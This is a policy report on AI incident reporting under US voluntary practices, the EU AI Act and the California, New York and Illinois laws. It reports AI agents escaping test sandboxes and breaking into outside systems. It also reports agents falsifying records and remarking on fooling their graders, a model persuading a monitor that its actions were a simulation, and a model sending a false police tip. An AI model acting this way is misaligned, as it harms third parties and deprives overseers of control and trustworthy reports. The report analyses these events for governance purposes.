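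**Preparation** would have helped most with the break-ins. The agencies recommend restricting agents' network access to an approved list where possible and routing any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and it failed.

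The agencies also want operators to tell agents clearly what is in scope. Anthropic's prompts for the hacking tests did not limit where a model could search and contained a false statement about internet access. In August, Anthropic advised its testing partners to write such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the machine.

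Other preparations include running drills, scoring incidents by severity and opening a channel for outsiders to report problems. This would help a company that finds strange activity on its servers and suspects a particular developer's agent, but it would not have helped the Philadelphia police, who had no reason to suspect one.

**Detection** covers both watching agents and checking that the monitors work. Monitors can fail, as one did when it accepted Mythos 5's story about a simulation. Anthropic found this weakness by replaying a real incident, which any developer with stored transcripts can do.

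**Responding** depends on evidence. According to Hoefer, the agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and write a report afterwards. How long companies keep the records limits what they can find later. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, by August it could not have found the January break-in.

**Recovery** means strengthening controls before agents start work again. OpenAI's experience in July supports this advice, since its agents found another way out within about a day after tests resumed. Anthropic paused its hacking tests on unreleased models while it added safeguards, and required outside partners to adopt similar ones before resuming their tests.

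Reports go to three audiences with different needs. An affected organisation needs to know which systems the agent reached and which credentials to replace. The government can compare reports from several companies, and its agencies have channels for reporting both incidents and near misses. The public needs less technical detail, but enough to judge whether the developer acted responsibly.

### What counts as a control incident

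The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they may define the task or preserve human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The event can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

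A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

The visa forms fit the definition of a control incident well. Anthropic intended the model to use a practice form, but the model sent applications to a live government site. They still count even though the department decided not to process them, because the definition does not require harm. Someone could still argue that 20 incomplete forms were not "significant". The agencies list severity scores as future work, so companies must make that judgement themselves for now.

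The **police tip** is harder to classify, but it is better read as a control incident to which poor instructions contributed. Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks on random web pages and had not forbidden it to submit forms, so the model stayed within the literal limits of its instructions. But the definition also includes implicit limits, and permission to use web forms hardly extends to inventing evidence about a murder. The company that wrote the instructions also decides what they implied, and it may prefer the reading under which it has nothing to report.

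The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes cases where hostile text misled the agent. In a prompt injection, for example, an agent might read a web page whose hidden text tells it to send its owner's files to a stranger, and then send them. The agencies treat this action as instructed, because an attacker directed it, and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. It may still be a cybersecurity incident, since someone has stolen information. If the agent had sent the same files without any such text, it would probably have been a control incident. To tell these cases apart, investigators need a log of what the agent read as well as what it did.

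An attempt blocked in time would usually be a near miss. Anthropic's new classifier looks for models trying to escape a test environment, stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But if an agent gets past one barrier before a second stops it, it has already compromised a security measure, and the event could count as an incident even if nothing left the company. Anthropic's review of recent internal tests found borderline cases in which models used misconfigurations in their test environments but did not compromise any system outside them.

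Near-miss reports are useful because they show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. But a blocking classifier could produce a great many of them, and most might concern harmless probing. NHTSA rejected near-miss reporting for cars because of the burden. A voluntary system lets AI companies start with the cases they consider informative, but it also lets them choose which ones the government sees.

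### Whether voluntary rules are enough

The practices do little for the people and organisations harmed. They recommend that companies coordinate with affected parties, but this advice is voluntary and gives the Philadelphia police no right to be told about a false tip by a certain date, see the records or recover their costs. The White House demand sounds stronger because it includes remediation, but without a stated penalty or procedure, a victim would have trouble making a company comply. In August, Casar and the other members of Congress had already called for hearings and federal guardrails.

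Voluntary reporting can also make the companies that search hardest look worse. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and published embarrassing results. A developer that kept few transcripts and searched none would have had nothing to publish, and might have looked safer. As with crash counts for driverless cars, a low count may reflect poor recording.

There is still a good case for starting with voluntary practices. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out the practices, so a detailed regulation could soon require outdated safeguards. Terms such as "significant" are also too vague to support penalties. If the law punished every missed report, companies might report many trivial incidents to be safe.

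Hoefer points out that a frank report records what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as an engineer. Companies may write less if they expect others to use their reports against them, unless the law gives candid reports some protection.

These arguments apply best to near misses and root-cause reports, where the methods are new and frankness matters most. They are weaker when applied to notifying victims. Once Anthropic knew that its model had sent a false tip to the police, it did not need a severity score or a full explanation of the model's behaviour to call the police.

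## Monitoring, logging and incident duties in the EU AI Act

The American incident practices are voluntary, but the European Union has put similar duties into law. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. A year later, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

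The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most powerful general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of these models already have to report serious incidents, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

### Duties for high-risk systems

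A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover. It can also be high-risk if its developer intends it for a listed use in one of eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The main duties on logs, monitoring and incidents are in five articles. The details of the last three come from the European Commission's *Article 26*, *Article 72* and *Article 73*.

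| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and warn the developer and authorities of risks and serious incidents |
| 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan |
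| 73 | Developer | Report serious incidents, investigate them and correct the cause |

Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Developers of other systems decide which events are relevant, and Article 12 does not require a tamper-evident log. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short, as it would have been for Anthropic's January break-in, which the company found in August.

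Participants in the NIST workshops said that developers often do not know what happens to their systems after customers deploy them. Article 26 addresses this problem by requiring the deployer to monitor the system and pass relevant information to the developer. The deployer must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

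A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms below. The developer must report the incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The table gives the deadlines, counted from when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

| Harm | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
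| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline falls to two days if the incident is also a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. A developer that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

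The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts it as a malfunction when, for example, a system performs worse than its developer stated in the technical documentation. Developers would then be accountable for the capabilities they state. By this definition, Epic's sepsis model malfunctioned at Michigan, where it was much less accurate than Epic's documents stated.

But a malfunction is reportable only if it leads to serious harm, and the Michigan study did not show such harm. The Act does not require reports of near misses. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 also limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights, and harm to patients falls under the EU's separate rules for devices.

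### A hiring tool, from a logged decision to a correction

Suppose a software company starts selling a tool in January 2028 that selects which job applications a recruiter will see. The company states in its documentation that equally qualified men and women pass at nearly equal rates. A retail chain uses the tool to fill warehouse jobs and tells applicants that it does, as Article 26 requires.

| Date in 2028 | Who acts | What happens |
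|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Employer | Uses the tool, which rejects a woman's application and logs the decision |
| June 5 | Applicant | Complains to the employer |
| June 12 | Employer | Finds a pattern in the logs, suspends the tool, and tells the developer and then the authority |
| June 12–22 | Developer | Investigates and finds the cause |
| June 22 | Developer | Reports to the national authority, five days before the 15-day limit |
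| By June 29 | Authority | Takes appropriate measures, and notifies the Commission and the bodies that protect fundamental rights |
| July | Developer | Corrects the tool |

The applicant's complaint proves little by itself, because a fair tool also rejects people. The employer therefore looks at 2,000 logged decisions, half on men and half on women. The tool passed 30% of the men and 24% of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 400, but the men might have been better qualified.

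The developer tests this by running the 1,000 women's applications through a copy of the tool with any mention of parental leave removed. This time 290 pass instead of 240. Under the draft guidance, a fault caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. At least 50 women would have reached a recruiter if the tool had ignored parental leave, so the developer has shown the causal link. The developer can run this test only because the log stored the applications and the software version as well as the rejections.

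Using a copy also keeps the developer within the law. During an investigation, Article 73 forbids the developer to alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause before informing the authorities. The draft guidance lists software updates, new settings and changes to log files among such alterations. Retraining the tool on June 13 without telling the authorities might have helped later applicants, but it could also have destroyed the evidence.

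The deployer is a check on the developer because it must notify the authority directly and must act if the developer does not respond. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that under the draft guidance, the developer's duties pass to the deployer after 24 hours without an answer.

The developer could still argue that it had nothing to report. The draft guidance limits reports on fundamental rights to breaches that significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale". One unfair rejection would probably not qualify, but fifty would be harder to dismiss, particularly as the guidance gives a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender as an example. If the tool did the same in three or more countries, the two-day limit might apply, and the report would be due by June 14.

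The starting date could also cause a dispute. Under Article 73, the 15-day limit runs from when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, but the draft guidance mentions only the developer when it explains that limit. In this example both learn of the pattern on the same day. If the employer had waited a month to tell the developer, the developer might already have missed its deadline.

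A company that breaks the reporting rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. None of this money goes to the rejected applicants. Article 73 requires the developer to correct the tool, but it does not require the employer to reconsider or compensate the 50 women.

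### What applies now

Developers and users of hiring tools do not have these duties yet. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The dates below come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
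| Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | August 2, 2026, but only formally |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26, for the listed uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26, for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the delay occurred because the technical standards that developers need to comply with the Act were late, and so were the arrangements for enforcing it in member states.

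The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a widely used copy of the law, gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed rules. Article 72 also requires developers to check their systems against requirements that do not yet apply. On the most sensible reading, the maker of a hiring tool has nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027, although the Act does not state this explicitly.

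The guidance isn't ready either. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft almost two months after the deadline, with comments due by November 7, and the guidance still appears to be a draft. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2, 2027, three months before the first developers will need it.

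Many older systems will be exempt even then. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system for one of the listed uses that is on the market before December 2, 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A hiring tool can drift without being modified, because the applicants or the jobs change. As long as nobody substantially modifies an old tool, an employer could therefore keep using it with no duty under the Act to monitor it.

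The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole authority over systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office will receive serious incident reports about these systems and can inspect companies on site. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office, while another company selling a similar tool based on the same model would report to a national authority.

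### Duties for the most powerful models

The Act treats some general-purpose models as a "systemic risk" because they are so capable that their failures could cause harm across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations poses this risk. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the developers of these models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".

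The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets deadlines in days for reporting incidents, which Article 55 does not. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| Harm | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
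| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Signatories agree to update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They keep their incident records for at least five years. They also agree to look for incidents, for example in news reports and public databases, and to let users and other companies report them.

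The Code also addresses the problem of many hands. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. OpenAI's leaders lacked such information during the July outage, when they did not know what another team had seen in May.

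The Commission has published a form for reporting these incidents and says that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies somewhat less afraid to report early, though a frank report can still embarrass them.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported

OpenAI notified EU authorities that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The Code lists cyberattacks among the breaches to report within five days, which gives a clear basis for the notification. OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their agents on July 20, so a first report would have been due by July 25.

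The Act's own definition fits the break-in less well because it does not mention cyberattacks. To qualify, the break-in would have to count as, for example, serious harm to property or a breach of a law that protects fundamental rights, such as data protection law.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act leaves room for this because Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), excludes from its scope research, testing and development of a model before it is "placed on the market or put into service".

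The break-in involved two models that had not been deployed, an internal prototype and a test copy of GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers could, however, use a version of Sol with more safeguards. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply to a model that had never reached the market.

The Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. This fits the purpose of the rules, since a model can attack a real company during testing as well as after release. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market.

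OpenAI did not file a formal report on another test incident, in which its models got out of a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that there was no report, and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv presented the omission as a breach of the rules but noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Without a clearer threshold, a developer can conclude that it has nothing to report, either honestly or because it would prefer not to report.

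Since August the AI Office has been able to restrict a dangerous model or order it off the EU market. That power does little about a prototype that was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit would rather have regulators check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, and perhaps restrict models' internet access until the companies fix the problems.

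The Commission has started by questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Its November request, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), covers how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, what the companies changed afterwards, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Unlike when they published their own accounts, the companies must now answer to an authority that can fine them.

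GovAI found that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to share the lessons routinely with one another. Better answers would not fill these gaps, so GovAI recommends requiring both, at least for sufficiently serious cases. It also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and stating explicitly that the reporting rules cover models in training, testing and internal use. Under such a rule, a regulator might have learned of OpenAI's June 27 alert two weeks before the break-in, if OpenAI had recognised the alert as a near miss.

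### Testing the duties against recorded incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how often companies already do what these rules require. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed those that were mainly deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams or copyright disputes, which left 480.

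The researchers then compared each incident with nine provisions from the AI Act, EU data protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. They used software to search the reports for keywords, such as words about monitoring or recalls, and combined the matches with the database's labels.

| Finding | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring in Article 72 | 77.1% |
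| No evidence of a report under Article 73, where the researchers judged it relevant | 82.9% |
| Someone recalled, suspended or removed the system | 57.5% |
| Internal monitoring detected the incident | 5.0% |

Companies seem to withdraw faulty systems fairly often, but usually after someone else has found the fault. That matches several cases already described, including the sepsis model and the Cruise crash.

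The study mostly measures what became public. Its first two figures do not show that companies broke the law, although it labels the incidents "non-compliant". Article 73 did not apply, even formally, until August 2026, and the database covers the whole world. A journalist who writes about a biased hiring tool may also not know whether its developer monitors it or has sent a confidential report to a regulator.

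Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial compliance with Article 72 in 87.5% of the 24 incidents that internal monitoring detected, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. They warn that 24 is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. But they also used how an incident was detected as part of their evidence of monitoring. Much of the gap therefore comes from the definition, and the study cannot show how much monitoring improves compliance.

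Databases compiled largely from press reports are biased toward visible incidents. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian makes the news, while an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never find out. Faults that a company catches and repairs privately are also likely to be missing, so the true share of incidents found internally is probably higher than 5%. These databases can show how AI systems fail but not how often, because they don't record how much the systems are used.

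Mandatory reports would include incidents that never reach the press. But under Article 73, the reports go to national authorities and the Commission, and nobody has to publish them. Researchers could repeat the study with this better data only if the authorities released it.

### Reliance on what developers say before release

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits AI systems that change little after release and does not suit agents. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the developer carries out this assessment itself.

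One of their examples shows how little such an assessment might reveal about an agent. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its offices, where it lost money at first but did much better after improvements. The same system then ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Its performance depended partly on who was trying to talk it into discounts. Running a shop is not among the listed high-risk uses, so Articles 72 and 73 would probably not apply to an agent like this.

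Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties for general-purpose models rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in tests.

The Act's duties that continue after release are meant to correct this weakness, but some of them are open to the same criticism. A developer writes its own monitoring plan, analyses the data, and decides whether its system caused the harm. The employer in the hiring example is the main independent check, because it holds its own logs and must report to the authority directly. A general-purpose model in a developer's internal test has no deployer to provide this check.

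Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that regulators who check on companies only periodically can intervene in what agents do. The Act's shortest reporting deadline is two days, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face took over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A report to the AI Office could have helped other companies protect themselves, but only OpenAI or Hugging Face could have stopped the attack in time.

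## Incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California has had an incident reporting law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), since January 1, 2026. OpenAI notified the EU that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but California officials concluded that the company did not have to report the break-in to them. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same definition of an incident, so the break-in would probably not count there either.

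### What SB 53 requires

The details below come from the enacted text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers frontier developers, which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's rules. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

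Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it identifies and responds to incidents. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model. Every three months, they normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

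A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

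The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or removes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

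A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone, so an agent that has escaped control without hurting anyone does not trigger the 24-hour deadline unless it has also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

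The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES may share them with other parts of government, and from January 2027 it must give the governor and legislature an annual summary that does not identify companies. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is required to review only developers' reports.

The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. They are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but would not face these penalties for failing to report.

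SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. A protected employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

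An outside assessor such as METR is not on the list of protected recipients, so this part of SB 53 would not protect an employee for speaking to one, whatever the facts about the three researchers OpenAI fired in October.

### "Trust but verify"

The approach behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared for Governor Gavin Newsom, which called it "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use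 the evidence to write better rules.

So far, California's SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A company must follow its own framework, but it can make compliance easy by writing a vague one. The law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is more useful because it makes some claims about capabilities and safety legally risky, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

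Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but write that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Members of the writing group have since joined Cal OES and Anthropic, so they know the subject well but are not detached from it.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The models were being tested and had not been deployed, but SB 53 has no general exemption for undeployed models, and Cal OES's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Whether the break-in had to be reported therefore depends on the law's definitions.

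| Kind of incident | What happened | Deciding words in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | No reported theft of a frontier model's weights, and no injuries | "death or bodily injury" |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack, with damage almost certainly far below $1 billion | "more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars" |
| Loss of control | OpenAI's agents got loose, but hurt nobody | "death or bodily injury" |
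| Deception of the developer | Agents falsified some of their records | "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Officials were right that the break-in did not cause the injuries or the scale of damage that most of the definition requires. The deception clause requires neither, so it is harder to dismiss. The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. This contradicts KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

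The falsified transcripts and the agents' comments about fooling the software that graded them were also some evidence of deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to get a better score, not to subvert its "controls or monitoring", and that small falsifications do not demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 does not specify how large an increase is material, so a reasonable official could accept that answer.

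But Snow spoke 16 days before the technical reports made the falsified records public. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not address the deception clause.

The break-in would have been reportable if the loss-of-control clause did not require death or injury. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, has no such requirement. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control.

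California may follow. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, 2026). The resulting proposals include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The proposals need legislation, which Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue quickly after taking office in January 2027 (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

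### Models below the threshold

A reporting duty under SB 53 also depends on how much computation the developer used to train the model. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. These included some that advanced the frontier.

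SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company uses $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train a base model and $4 \times 10^{25}$ on reinforcement learning. Neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but the total does:

$7 \times 10^{25} + 4 \times 10^{25} = 1.1 \times 10^{26}$

Kaplan's statement therefore puts a model outside the law's scope only if the figure includes all the later training. The statute also does not address some computation that a developer might leave out, such as the computation a larger model uses to write training material for a smaller one.

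Even if most of the 2026 models fall below the threshold on the legal count, Anthropic still has duties as a frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above it. But its framework need not cover the smaller models, and it need not publish a transparency report when it releases them. If one of them escaped from a test and killed somebody, SB 53 would encourage Anthropic to report the incident but would not require it. The whistleblower rules are broader because they cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size.

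Outsiders can't easily check which models SB 53 covers. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high, so someone relying on them could have wrongly assumed that the law covered a model. Although the law is meant to verify what developers claim, whether it applies depends on a developer's own figure.

The gap will probably widen as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of capability halves every year. A model that took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train in 2025 would take $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ in 2026 and $7.5 \times 10^{25}$ in 2027, when the law would no longer cover it even though it would be just as dangerous. California's legislature anticipated some of this. It required the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after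 that, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) sets the same thresholds and lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law, and New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets the reporting deadlines. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

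| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
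| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The newer laws in New York and Illinois improve on California's by shortening the reporting deadline and changing when it starts. Once a company has good reason to believe that an incident occurred, it cannot put off the deadline by continuing to investigate. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its agents on July 20. If the break-in had counted as a reportable incident, the report would have been due by August 4 under California's law and by July 23 under a 72-hour deadline. But the newer laws use California's definition of an incident, so events outside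 that definition still do not have to be reported under them.

New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Illinois has a similar rule, which requires companies to name their main owners and a contact for government inquiries.

The biggest difference is that Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result. Auditors can read the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of their report within 30 days of receiving it.

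The audit partly answers the objection that nobody systematically verifies compliance, but it covers the law's section on frameworks and transparency, not the separate section on incident reports. An auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedures for identifying incidents, but would not necessarily search its logs for incidents it had failed to report.

Penalties in Illinois are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the law gives victims no right to sue for a violation.

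### Objections to state rules

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Scott Wiener, the California state senator who later wrote SB 53. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. According to Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". Newsom thought the bill might hold back innovation, and argued that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence.

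The events of 2026 undercut the claim that the danger was hypothetical. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The worry about false confidence has proved better founded, since SB 53, like SB 1047, covers only the largest models, and Anthropic now appears to build leading models below SB 53's threshold.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. According to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups raised concerns about liability, the lack of auditing standards and the effect on open-source work. The concern about standards is reasonable, because without agreed standards an auditor may check only that the paperwork exists.

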